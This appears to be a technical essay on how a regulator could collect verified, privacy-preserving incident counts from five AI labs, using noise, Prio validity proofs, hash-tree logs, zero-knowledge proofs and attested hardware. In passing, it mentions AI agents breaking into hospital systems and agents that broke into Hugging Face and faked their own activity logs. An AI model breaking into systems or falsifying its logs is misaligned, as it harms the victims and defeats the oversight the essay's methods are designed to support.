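The privacy parameters of separate figures don't have to be summed when each person appears in only one of them. The labs could therefore publish all 40 incident categories with an overall parameter of 1, as long as nobody was counted in more than one category. Each count would get noise of about 1.4. But 54 incidents spread over 40 categories average 1.35 per category, so the noise would be about as large as the counts, and three or four broad categories would be more useful.

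Quarterly reports raise the same problem over time. For someone who could appear in every report, a parameter of 1 each quarter adds up to 4 in a year and 20 in five years. *e*^20 is about 485 million, so little of the guarantee would be left. To keep the sum of the parameters at 1 over five years, the labs would have to use 0.05 each quarter, and the noise would grow to about 28, half the total. The labs can avoid this if they only want to hide single incidents, because each incident belongs to one quarter and its parameter stays at 1.

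How much a published parameter protects a person therefore depends on whether it covers one conversation or all of that person's conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total parameter of at most 0.04, which is very strict, but it covers only one conversation. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, the parameter could be as high as 4.

Repeating the same query is especially risky. If the aggregators ran the same quarter's sum 100 times with fresh noise, the regulator could average the results and reduce the noise to about 0.14, which is small enough to reveal the exact total. Noise of 1 or 2 also wouldn't hide the jump of 20 if Lab C corrected its figure and the labs republished the total.

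### What a median can and can't do

Adding noise limits what a reader can learn about one lab, while using a median limits how much one lab can change the result. The true figures are 0, 4, 7, 12 and 31, so the median is 7. When Lab C submits 11 instead of 31, the median is still 7.

The median stays between 4 and 7 whatever Lab C submits, because two of the other labs have 4 or fewer and two have 7 or more. But Lab C could bring the mean down to 4.6 by reporting 0 or push it up to 209.2 by reporting 1,023.

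For this reason, the Tor Project, which runs the Tor anonymity network, chose a median for statistics on its hidden services, which are websites that people can reach only through Tor. Protocols for adding numbers can't compute a median directly. In the method Melis and colleagues developed, each reporting server marks its value in a Count Sketch and encrypts the table. The authorities add the encrypted tables and decrypt only the number of values in the lower half of the range. This shows which half contains the median, and they repeat the process on that half. With 1,000 possible values, they need ten rounds.

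They tested the method on 1,200 artificial values that resembled Tor's. A sketch of 165 counters, 16.5% of the full list, was a good compromise between size and accuracy, but considerably smaller sketches missed the true median by more than 20%. Results on real data were uneven. For London's wards, 165 counters gave a median population of 13,215, close to the true 13,600, but a median crime rate of about 48 when the true figure was 69.

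Each of the ten decrypted counts needs its own noise, and one value affects three rows of the table, so the method needs about 30 times as much noise as a single exact count. With a privacy parameter of 0.5, the noise had little effect on accuracy, but at lower values the error grew exponentially. Melis and colleagues concluded that the method gives only limited protection.

Five labs could use 1,024 exact counters instead of a sketch, and the search would again take ten rounds. But the intermediate counts would reveal something about individual labs. With the true figures, the regulator would learn that five labs had 31 incidents or fewer but only four had 15 or fewer, so one lab had between 16 and 31. A more general form of secure computation could hide these counts and reveal only the median.

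For incident reporting, the median discards much of what the regulator needs to know. It would be 7 whether Lab C had 31 incidents or 1,000. It gives Lab C no more weight than Lab D, although Lab C handles 37.5% of the conversations. It can't be divided by the 4 billion conversations to get a rate, and it doesn't measure the total harm. It also protects against false reports only when they are a minority. If every lab's classifier misses half its incidents, the median will be about half what it should be.

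A median is better suited to questions about a typical lab, such as how many days labs take to confirm an incident. To count incidents, the regulator needs the total, which Lab C's false report of 11 lowers by 20.

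## Checking that each number is well formed

Lab C's false report lowers the total by 20, but without further protection Lab C could lower it much further. In the two-server example, it could enter −20, which is 9,980 modulo 10,000, by sending 6,420 to the first server and 3,560 to the second. Neither server would notice, and the regulator would get 12 + 7 − 20 + 0 + 4 = 3. Lab C would have hidden all its own incidents and 20 of the other labs'.

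Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio to stop this. They had consumer apps in mind. For example, a developer who wants a place on an app store's home page could inflate the app's popularity by reporting a huge number from one phone. Honest mistakes can do as much damage. A lab that typed its count of 1.5 billion conversations into the incidents field would ruin the total, and nobody could see which lab had done it. A validity proof lets the servers reject absurd numbers without reading them, as someone checking an ordinary survey would do by looking through the answers.

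### Writing the number in bits

The five labs have agreed to report whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, the range that ten binary digits, or bits, can express.

| Number | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Prio3, a lab splits each of the ten bits into shares rather than the whole number. Each server can still compute its share of the whole number on its own, by multiplying its bit shares by 512, 256 and so on down to 1 and adding the results. The lab also has to show that every bit is 0 or 1. Otherwise it could enter −20 as the last bit and 0 for the other nine, and so report −20.

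The test is whether *b*² − *b* = 0, or equivalently *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0. A product of ordinary numbers is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so *b* must be 0 or 1. This also holds modulo a prime, but not modulo 10,000, where 625 × 624 = 390,000 counts as zero, so a lab could submit 625 in place of a bit and pass the test. The real protocol therefore needs a prime modulus, and for sums Prio3 uses one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

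The IRTF draft allows any maximum, not just 1,023, by changing the value of the top bit. For a maximum of 1,000, the top bit counts for 489 instead of 512, so all ten bits add up to exactly 1,000 and no combination can exceed it. The lab and the servers have to agree on the maximum. If a lab assumed 1,023 and the servers used 1,000, the lab's 600 would pass the check but count as 577. DAP prevents this by binding the agreed settings to every encrypted report.

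### Checking the bits on shares

Servers can easily add numbers they hold as shares, but multiplying them is harder. Suppose two servers work modulo 101 and hold 4 and 98 as shares of a bit. The shares add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101, so the bit is 1. If each server squares its own share, the results add up to 25 instead of 1, because the square of a sum includes a term that needs both shares. The lab therefore does the multiplication itself, and the servers check its answer at a random point.

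Barnes (2026) explains the idea for a single bit in the August draft of the IRTF specification. With small numbers, the full check works like this:

1. The lab picks a random secret, say 5. It draws a straight line that equals 5 at *t* = 0 and equals its bit at *t* = 1. For a bit of 1, the line is 5 − 4*t*.
2. The lab squares the line and subtracts the line, which gives the curve 16*t*² − 36*t* + 20. It sends each server a share of the bit, the secret and the curve.
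3. The servers combine their shares of the curve at *t* = 1. The value there should be *b*² − *b*, so they check that it is zero.
4. The servers pick another point at random, say *t* = 3, and combine their shares of the line and the curve there. They check that the curve equals the line squared minus the line.

Suppose a lab enters 3 where a bit should be. The correct curve would equal 6 at *t* = 1 and fail the third step, so the lab has to send a different curve to pass.

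| | Honest bit, 1 | False bit, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 5 − 4*t* | 5 − 2*t* |
| Curve the lab sends | 16*t*² − 36*t* + 20 | 4*t*² − 24*t* + 20 |
| Curve at *t* = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line at *t* = 3 | −7 | −1 |
| Line squared minus line at *t* = 3 | 56 | 2 |
| Curve at *t* = 3 | 56 | −16 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The real proof puts all ten bits on one longer curve. Two different curves of this kind can cross at only a limited number of points, so a false curve passes only if the servers happen to pick one of them. For the original Prio, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh put the chance that a bad number gets through at no more than

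(2*M* + 1) / |*F*|,

where *M* is the number of multiplications in the check, here 10, and |*F*| is the number of values a share can take. With a prime modulus of 10,007, a bad number might pass about once in 477 attempts. Prio3's proof differs in its details, but with its far larger modulus the chance is below one in 500 quadrillion.

The servers learn only that the number passed the check. In the honest example, they see that the line equals −7 at *t* = 3, but a bit of 0 with a secret of 54 would have given the same value modulo 101, so this value does not reveal the bit. They must not choose *t* = 1, because the line's value there is the bit itself. The number stays private even if one of the two servers is dishonest.

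The lab must not know the random point in advance, or it could send a curve that is right at that point but wrong almost everywhere else. The servers therefore derive the point from a key that they keep secret from the labs. A lab that ran a server would have the key and could get any number accepted, which is a good reason not to let each lab run one. For lists, such as counts for 40 categories of incident, Prio3 derives some of the randomness for the check from the shares themselves, so a dishonest lab could try one set of shares after another on its own computer until one passed. The IRTF draft doubles the length of the modulus for lists to make this search infeasible.

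The checks take little computation. In the 2017 test with five servers, adding validity proofs to the privacy protection reduced the rate only from 2,687 to 2,608 submissions a second. The proofs roughly halved the rate for the largest submissions tested, but that would still make no practical difference to five labs.

### Both 31 and 11 pass

Every bit of 31 and of 11 is 0 or 1, so Lab C's false report passes, and the servers can't distinguish its proof from an honest one. Geoghegan and colleagues write in the October 2026 draft of DAP that a VDAF can check that a measurement is valid, "not that it is true". The 30-second task reported as 60 seconds passes for the same reason. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of cars reporting their speed. If reports are limited to 200 km/h, a car can't report 100,000 km/h, but a faulty one can still report the wrong speed within the limit.

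A stricter check would make lying slightly harder. Prio can test any relation built from additions and multiplications, including relations between several hidden numbers. Suppose the regulator asks each lab for five counts: conversations handled, conversations scanned, flags raised, flags reviewed and incidents confirmed. Lab C could prove that no count is larger than the one before it by showing that each difference is zero or more. This would catch a lab that claimed to have reviewed more flags than it raised. But it would not show whether a lab with 150,000 reviewed flags had confirmed 11 incidents or 31, because both counts would pass.

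Prio's proof also needs at least two servers, so it doesn't work with the pairwise masks that otherwise suit five labs best. The BBC system of Melis and colleagues relies on everyone following the protocol. Dekker and Erkin (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation*, found that many designs assume honest users, and that several of their designers suggest zero-knowledge proofs and commitments as the remedy. A commitment is a short value that fixes a number without revealing it. The lab would commit to its count, then prove that the committed number lies between 0 and 1,023 and that the same number is under the mask. Dekker and Erkin consider such proofs too demanding for users with little computing power, but a frontier lab could run them easily. Like Prio's proof, they show only that the number is well formed, so Lab C can still commit to a false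 count of 11.

A commitment to a small number can also reveal it. Dekker and Erkin propose a more efficient protocol that puts sources into overlapping groups and checks whether each group's total is in range. A source with the number *m* and the mask *s* sends *m* + *s* and commits to the mask by sending *g*^*s*, which lets the aggregator calculate *g*^*m*. Recovering *m* from this is infeasible if *m* could be almost anything, but an incident count has only 1,024 possible values, so the aggregator could look it up in a table of powers of *g*. Labs should use commitments that mix in a fresh random number each time.

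### How far dishonest sources can move the total

If every source has to report a number between 0 and *M*, *k* dishonest sources can move the total by at most *k* × *M*, because a true number and a false one in that range can't differ by more than *M*. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the true total.

| Sources and what they report | Range | Dishonest sources | True total | Largest possible error |
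|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million phones: did the owner use AI today? | 0 or 1 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| A million phones: did the owner suffer a particular rare harm? | 0 or 1 | 1,000 | 54 | 1,000 |
| Five labs: how many incidents? | 0 to 1,023 | 1 | 54 | 1,023 |

The first total is safe, because 1,000 dishonest users can change it by only 0.25%. Even with a million users, the same 1,000 people could swamp the 54 real cases in the second total. With five labs, a single dishonest one could report a number 19 times the true total.

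Labs are more likely to understate their incidents than to exaggerate them, and only the check's lower limit of zero restricts understatement. It stops Lab C from submitting −20, which would cancel out other labs' incidents, but Lab C can still report zero and hide all 31 of its own. Lowering the maximum from 1,023 to 50 would not change this.

### Why a better protocol would not catch the lie

The incorruptible helper that Lindell and Pinkas use as their standard adds up whatever numbers the parties hand over. Cryptographers call a dishonest party's freedom to hand over a different number "input substitution". A validity proof gives the helper one extra task. Su, Bangalore and colleagues (2025), in *SCIF*, write this task out for a secure aggregation system with several servers. The helper stores the number *X*ᵢ that each source sends and announces

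*Y* = sum of *P*(*X*ᵢ) × *X*ᵢ,

where *P* is 1 for a valid number and 0 for an invalid one. If Lab C sends −20, the helper leaves it out and announces 23. If Lab C sends 11, the helper includes it as before. Nothing in the formula depends on what happened at the lab.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness so that a result is acceptable if the dishonest sources could have produced it by choosing permitted numbers. The four honest labs had 23 incidents between them, and Lab C may enter any number from 0 to 1,023, so every total from 23 to 1,046 is acceptable.

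A more demanding definition of "well formed" would not catch a false count. If Lab C had 31 incidents but ran the protocol exactly as if it had 11, its messages would be the same as if the count were true, apart from random choices. Any test that relies only on those messages will therefore accept a false 11 as often as a true one. This applies to every kind of cryptographic proof, including proofs about a lab's stored records if the lab could have written the records to match.

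An exception would need evidence that differs between the two quarters and that Lab C can't control. Kursawe's scheme for smart meters seems to use such evidence, because it detects false readings by comparing their sum with the true total. The aggregator has to know that total beforehand, as Dekker and Erkin point out. An electricity company might know it from a meter on the supply to a whole street, but a regulator that already knew there had been 54 incidents wouldn't need to ask the labs.

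Special hardware doesn't guarantee that the records are accurate either. The IRTF draft suggests that an application might do without validity checks if every source's software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The software would then add up Lab C's records correctly, but Lab C would still supply them.

The most useful near-exception is a variant of Prio in which the servers apply a secret test. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest it for detecting spam without showing spammers the rules. If 15 companies had told a regulator that Lab C's model broke into their systems, the servers could reject any count below 15 from Lab C, without anyone seeing the count and without Lab C learning the threshold. Lab C's count of 11 would fail, but a false count of 16 would pass. The regulator would still need the companies' reports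 to set the threshold. This variant protects the labs' numbers only if the servers follow the protocol, whereas ordinary Prio keeps them private even from a server that doesn't.

### Dishonest servers

A validity proof limits what the sources can submit, but not what the servers can report. In the earlier two-server example, the servers' totals were 9,075 and 959, which gave 34. If the second server reports 939 instead, the regulator gets 14 and cannot detect the change, because 939 looks as random as 959. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that an aggregator can also omit reports or manipulate the check on a single report. The limit of *k* × *M* does not apply to a server's actions, so one dishonest server can distort the result more than all five labs together.

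Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh decided not to defend against dishonest servers because the defence weakens privacy. If a system with *s* servers stays correct when *k* of them are faulty, it can keep the numbers private from at most *s* − *k* − 1 servers working together. For a two-server system that tolerates one faulty server, that limit is zero, so a single server could read every lab's count. DAP has exactly two servers, so it can't offer both protections, and its designers chose privacy.

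SCIF uses more servers to get some of each. It works as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest, so it needs at least four servers to tolerate one dishonest server. With four, Lab C splits its number into four random pieces and gives each server a different set of three. Each piece is then on three servers, and if one of them changes it, the other two outvote it. No server can read the number alone, because each lacks one piece. Under SCIF, a dishonest server also can't stop the calculation or exclude an honest lab's number.

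The drawback is that any two of the four servers together hold all the pieces and could read Lab C's count, whereas Prio with four servers would keep it private from any three. A regulator would also have to find four independent operators, and finding even a second is hard. Computing power is not an obstacle. Su and colleagues tested SCIF with 500 sources that each submitted 10,000 numbers. Each source needed less than 10 seconds and the servers less than 40. Even when up to 40% of the sources misbehaved, the run took under 90 seconds.

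Armadillo, designed for training a model jointly on many users' devices, uses a single server instead. The sources encrypt their numbers, the server adds the encrypted numbers, and a second, smaller aggregation adds the keys so that the server can unlock only the sum. Each source also proves that it did its part correctly and that its number is in range, so dishonest sources can affect the result only by misreporting within the range. The process takes three rounds of messages, while an earlier system with the same guarantee needed more than ten for 1,000 sources.

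Ma and colleagues make two assumptions that matter for labs. The first is that fewer than a third of the sources are dishonest or drop out, so with five labs, only one can do either. The second is that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn the sources' data. It is reasonable to assume a regulator would follow the protocol when computing the total, because it wants the right answer. But the labs would also have to rely on this assumption for their privacy, and they may be less comfortable with that.

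### Invented users

The limit of *k* × *M* gives little protection if one dishonest person can pose as thousands of sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts values from 80 to 250 cm. The survey would reject a report of 400 cm, but someone could still raise the average by submitting many false reports of 250 cm.

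Invented sources are a risk when the numbers come from users or business customers, but not when they come from five labs that sign their reports. Because no valid number is negative, invented sources can raise the incident total but never lower it. A rival or a prankster could therefore make a lab look worse by inventing sources that report incidents. The lab itself would gain from invented customers only if the regulator divided the incidents by the number of reports. If 10,000 customers report 500 incidents, the rate is 5 per 100 customers. If the lab adds 10,000 invented customers who all report zero, the rate falls to 2.5 per 100.

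DAP leaves the defence to whoever sets up the system. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating each source and limiting how many reports it can send. Both are practical for business customers, who could register a signing key with the regulator before the first quarter. The lab should not run this register, since it could enrol any number of fake customers. Authentication is much harder for an app that people use without logging in, and Geoghegan and colleagues see no obvious way to do it.

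## Tying the number to the lab's own records

An inspector could catch Lab C reporting 11 incidents when its reviewers had confirmed 31, unless the lab had deleted 20 entries from its records first. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "edit problem". Someone who receives information can't tell whether the organisation that stores it has altered it. A lab can rule out later edits by committing to its records as it makes them. It can then prove that its figure follows from those records, or let a protected processor count them with code that the regulator has approved.

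### A log that reveals later changes

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. If Lab C gave the regulator a hash of its whole log, the log would no longer match the hash after any later edit. But the regulator would need the whole log to check a single entry.

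A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose the log has four entries. Lab C hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

Editing the third entry changes *h*₃, *h*₃₄ and the root. To show the regulator that entry, Lab C sends it along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, and the regulator recalculates the root. A log of 1.5 billion entries has 31 levels of pairing, so Lab C would send 31 hashes, just under a kilobyte. As with commitments to small counts, Lab C should mix a fresh random number into each entry's hash so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short entry.

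The root is the commitment, and Lab C lodges it with the regulator at regular intervals. If it lodges a root every hour, each one covers about 690,000 new conversations, and the lab has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed. With a single root at the end of the quarter, it would have up to three months. Hourly roots add up to only about 70 kilobytes per lab per quarter. Commitments can also be more frequent. In *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), simulated internet routers committed to their traffic logs every five seconds. If each new root also covers the previous one, the latest root commits the lab to the whole history.

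Publishing the roots would also expose a lab that gave different roots to different regulators. If Lab C sent its roots privately, it could give California and the European Commission roots computed from different versions of its log, and neither would know.

A single incident produces several entries. A model might break into a hospital's system on Monday, the classifier might flag the conversation on Wednesday, and reviewers might confirm the incident on Friday. Lab C commits to each entry as it is made. An honest lab can still correct mistakes, but only by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. The regulator could ask for the number of reversed decisions as well as the number of incidents, and could ask the lab to explain a cluster such as twenty reversals in the last week of a quarter.

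### Proving a count over hidden entries

Lab C could show the regulator 11 confirmed incidents with their hashes, but this would prove only that its log contains at least 11. To show there isn't a twelfth, it has to account for every entry. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal any of the entries.

The proof treats the log as a table and adds two columns. The first is a marker *b*, which is 1 if the entry records a confirmed incident in the right quarter and 0 otherwise. The second is *t*, the running total of the markers.

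| Entry | Reviewers' decision | Marker *b* | Running total *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Incident | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Harmless | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Incident | 1 | 2 |

Lab C has to prove that the entries hash to the root it lodged, that every marker matches its entry, that each running total equals the previous one plus the marker, and that the last running total is the reported figure. *PoneglyphDB* (2024), a system that proves the answers to database queries are correct, computes sums and counts with a similar column of running totals.

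The proof turns the columns into curves and checks them at random points, much as Prio checks bits. Prio needs two servers to choose the point, but here the lab can calculate it by hashing its commitments to the curves. The lab must therefore fix the curves before it learns the point. A single regulator can then check the proof, so the method suits the pairwise masks that five labs would probably use.

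An and colleagues built a complete system like this for internet providers that want to prove, for example, that they don't slow down a competitor's traffic. The provider combines the routers' logs into one table and proves that these are the logs the routers committed to. It then answers questions about the table, with a proof for each answer. When the researchers altered a log after the commitment, the system could no longer produce a valid proof.

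Each proof was only 256 bytes and took 3 milliseconds to check, but the proofs were slow to make. On a 16-core machine, combining the logs for 3,000 records took about 87 minutes, and answering one question took another 16. At that speed, combining the logs for all of Lab C's 1.5 billion conversations would take about 83 years.

Most of the delay came from updating the hash tree inside software that can prove any program's result. An and colleagues point out that specialised software can prove 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop. At that rate, Lab C's tree would take less than an hour and a half, assuming each entry needs only one hash, or about 3 billion in total. *ZKProphet* (2025) found that graphics processors, which frontier labs have in large numbers, can make proofs up to about 200 times faster than ordinary processors.

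Lab C can also avoid most of the work by proving the count over only the table of its reviewers' decisions. That table covers 150,028 flagged conversations, which is within the range researchers have already tested. PoneglyphDB took 5.5 seconds to commit to a database of 120,000 rows and 10.9 seconds for one of 240,000, after a one-time setup of less than 14 minutes. *VerfGraph* (2026), which handles networks of linked records, also includes a proof for counts, tested at up to the same scale. The computation required is therefore no reason for a lab to refuse to provide a proof.

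### Getting the proven number into the sum

A proof that openly stated Lab C's figure would defeat the purpose of secure aggregation. Lab C can instead commit to its count *n* by picking a random number *r* and publishing

*c* = *g*^*n* × *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are public group elements, as in the encryption method. The random number hides the count completely, and Lab C has no practical way to find a different *n* and *r* that give the same *c*. It then proves that the *n* inside *c* equals the last running total in its log.

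These commitments also let the regulator check the total. If each lab commits to its true count, multiplying the five commitments gives

*g*^54 × *h*^*R*,

where *R* is the sum of the random numbers. The labs run the secure sum twice, once for the counts and once for the random numbers, so the regulator learns both totals and can see whether they match the product. If Lab C proves a count of 31 but puts 11 into the sum, the regulator receives 34, and *g*^34 × *h*^*R* doesn't match. No individual count comes out.

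The mismatch wouldn't show which lab caused it. To identify that lab, each one would have to give a further proof that the number under its mask is the one it committed to. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) treats such identification as essential, because a participant who stays anonymous can block an audit without risk. The paper's system, Arc, audits models that several organisations have trained together on private data. It ensures that nobody substitutes different data at the audit, and does this up to 10,000 times faster than the earlier methods the paper compares it with. A regulator would need the same assurance if it asked six weeks later for the incidents by category.

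Each lab also has to prove that its committed count is in the agreed range, which takes little time or data. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) measured a proof that a hidden number is below a limit. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long.

The closest design to a full reporting system deals with government surveillance. US judges often seal the orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data, so the public has little idea how many there are. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes that judges, police and companies publish commitments to each step they take and prove in zero knowledge that the steps are consistent, for example that a company's response follows from a judge's order. The courts would then use secure computation to publish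 totals, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times. The paper reports that the methods were fast enough for the whole federal judiciary of about 900 judges. In this system, three parties with different interests record the same events, whereas Lab C writes its log alone.

### Letting a protected processor do the counting

The second route relies on a trusted execution environment, or protected processor. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, explain that it isolates code and data even from the machine's operating system. Through attestation, the processor signs a statement that lets a distant party check that the hardware is genuine and which code is running on it. For the five labs, this could work as follows:

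1. The regulator and the labs publish the counting code. Anyone can compile it and calculate the hash of the finished program.
2. Lab C runs the program in a protected processor and feeds it the log. The program rebuilds the hash tree and stops if the root differs from the one that Lab C lodged.
3. The program counts the incidents and masks the result for the secure sum. The processor signs the masked number, the root and the program's hash.
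4. The regulator checks the signature using the chip maker's keys, and the program's hash against the published code.

The main advantage of a protected processor over a zero-knowledge proof is that it can run a program that includes a language model. Gopalakrishna rules proofs of a language model's output out of scope. With protected processors, the regulator could have the same classifier search all the conversations at all five labs, with the same threshold. Lab C could then no longer find fewer incidents by quietly raising its own threshold.

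A regulator would also need to limit how often the program runs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Lab C could run the classifier ten times and submit the lowest count.

Gopalakrishna built a prototype that combines the two routes by binding an attestation to a zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can swap either for another. The combination is meant to show that a particular program read the number and that the statement proven about it is true. The test used a mock attestation authority, so it shows that the two parts work together but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

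### Google's system for its Recorder app

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) describes a working Google system that applies these ideas to AI use. The system measures what people record with the Recorder app on Pixel phones, such as notes to themselves or business meetings, and covers only users who have agreed to share data to improve the app.

A phone encrypts a transcript before uploading it and attaches a list of the processing steps it allows. A key service, which itself runs in a protected processor, releases the decryption key only to programs on that list. One of these programs runs Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, to sort transcripts by topic. Another counts the transcripts in each topic and adds random noise to the counts, with a privacy parameter ε of 1. Google receives only the noisy counts.

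Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains the key service's software and the list of allowed steps. Outsiders can read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the log. This lets them verify that Google's staff can't read the transcripts and that every published total contains noise, subject to what Lagzdin and Ramage call "known weaknesses" in current hardware.

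The technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), describes these limits more exactly. It warns that information may leak through the timing of programs or the length of encrypted data. Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time, and nothing stops someone from submitting invented ones. Lagzdin and Ramage say that the noise protects a user, but Cheu and colleagues say that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if each user uploads once.

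The biggest gap for a regulator is that the attestation doesn't cover the model's prompt. Google can change the prompt without changing the list of allowed steps, because the noise protects users whatever question the model answers. That is sensible for a system designed to protect privacy, but outsiders can't use the attestation to check what the model was counting. If Lab C used the same design, it could ask the model to find only break-ins at banks, report the result as all break-ins, and still have a valid attestation. A regulator would have to require the signed statement to include the prompt, the model and the threshold.

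The key service keeps a protected record of how often the programs have used each upload, so that Google can't average out the noise by repeating a query. This is particularly useful for incident counts, where the same mechanism could limit Lab C's classifier to one run per quarter.

### OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a smaller test in 2024, in which OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried out a protected graphics processor. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private.

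In place of their secrets, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. Both sides reviewed and signed the evaluation code, which then ran on a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds was computing and data transfer, so people spent most of the time agreeing on what to run. Five labs and a regulator would presumably need longer, but they could reuse the counting code every quarter.

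The protection depended on both sides trusting Microsoft and NVIDIA, whose services checked the attestations. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and the researchers warned that larger clusters could leak secrets through the timing of messages between processors. The pilot also didn't examine usage logs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists protection against a company deleting its model's logs as a possible future addition. The pilot therefore gives good evidence that a lab and a government can agree on shared code, but very little about incident counts.

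### Who owns the machine

Research in 2025 and 2026 found that someone with physical control of a machine can defeat the protections of current trusted execution environments. Companies usually buy this protection to guard against a cloud provider's staff or other customers. In incident reporting, the machine would belong to Lab C, the company under examination, or to a cloud supplier that earns a great deal from it. If either broke the protection, Lab C could attach a genuine-looking attestation to any figure.

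Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker is independent of the company running the system. This assumption may not hold for labs that design their own chips. Google hopes to extend its system to its own AI processors and would then be vouching for its own hardware.

The regulator could reduce the risk by putting the machine in a building that neither the lab nor its supplier controls. Otherwise someone has to guard it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to watch such equipment for the foreseeable future. Google is also relying less on hardware. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design in which cryptographic aggregation protects users' data and the protected processors add a second layer. This helps keep data secret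 if the hardware fails, but it does not address Lab C's false count.

For a plain count of reviewers' decisions, the zero-knowledge proof seems better because it requires no trust in Lab C's machines. Attested hardware is worth its extra risk when the regulator also wants control over the classifier.

### What the evidence certifies

| Evidence | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Hourly roots | Lab C hasn't changed, removed or backdated an entry since it lodged the root |
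| Zero-knowledge proof | The figure is the correct count of the entries marked as incidents in that log |
| Matching commitments | The total is the sum of the figures that the five labs proved |
| Attestation | The published code produced the figure from that log, provided nobody broke into the processor |

If Lab C's log contains 31 confirmed incidents, it can no longer report 11, and it can't delete 20 entries after the quarter ends. To cheat, it would have to decide much earlier, before anyone knows the total or whether the other labs had a bad quarter. More of its staff would also have to take part, since reviewers make these entries throughout the quarter.

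But the log may be wrong from the start. Lab C's reviewers could discuss suspicious conversations in a meeting and log only those that managers want to count. They could record 20 break-ins as customer-authorised tests. Lab C could also alter entries in the hour before it lodges the next root. In each case, the log contains 11 incidents, so the proof of 11 is valid.

A lab's logs can be false even if its managers didn't tamper with them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI had committed to those logs an hour later, the commitment would have preserved the faked entries.

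None of these papers claims to solve this problem. An and colleagues assume that the routers record traffic correctly, and their system guards only against later changes to the records. Gopalakrishna calls the problem the source-integrity gap. A proof concerns the number someone committed to and can't show that it matches the original record. Frankle and colleagues write that a match between a log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone".

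If Lab C mislabelled 20 break-ins, the conversations are still in its log, and an attested classifier or an inspector could find them. If Lab C never recorded the conversations, its log is unaltered but incomplete, and searching it won't reveal them. The regulator would then need records that Lab C doesn't control.

### Opening one lab's records later

A regulator that normally sees only the total can use even an incomplete log to investigate one lab. Suppose that months after the five labs report, a hospital tells the regulator that Lab C's model broke into its system on a particular Monday. The regulator already holds the root for each hour of that day, so it can demand the entries for the hour of the break-in and the hashes that connect them to the root. Lab C can't rewrite the entries, and the regulator learns nothing about the rest of the log or the other four labs.

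Lab C may answer that it has no such entry. It can prove this if it sorts each hour's entries before building the tree, for example by the address of the system that the model contacted. It then shows two entries in consecutive positions, one with an address before the hospital's and one with an address after it, so there can be no entry for the hospital between them. The proof would clear Lab C of hiding the entry after the quarter ended, but it would also show that the log left out a break-in for which the hospital has evidence. Lab C couldn't add the missing entry and claim it had been there all along.

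The regulator can also demand the figure itself. Lab C would reveal its count and the random number *r*, and the regulator would check that they produce the published commitment *c*. The regulator would then learn that Lab C's count is 31 and that the other labs' counts add up to 23, but not what each of those counts is. The surveillance system that Frankle and colleagues designed uses commitments in a similar way. The public can see that a sealed order exists and can ask the court for it once the seal expires.

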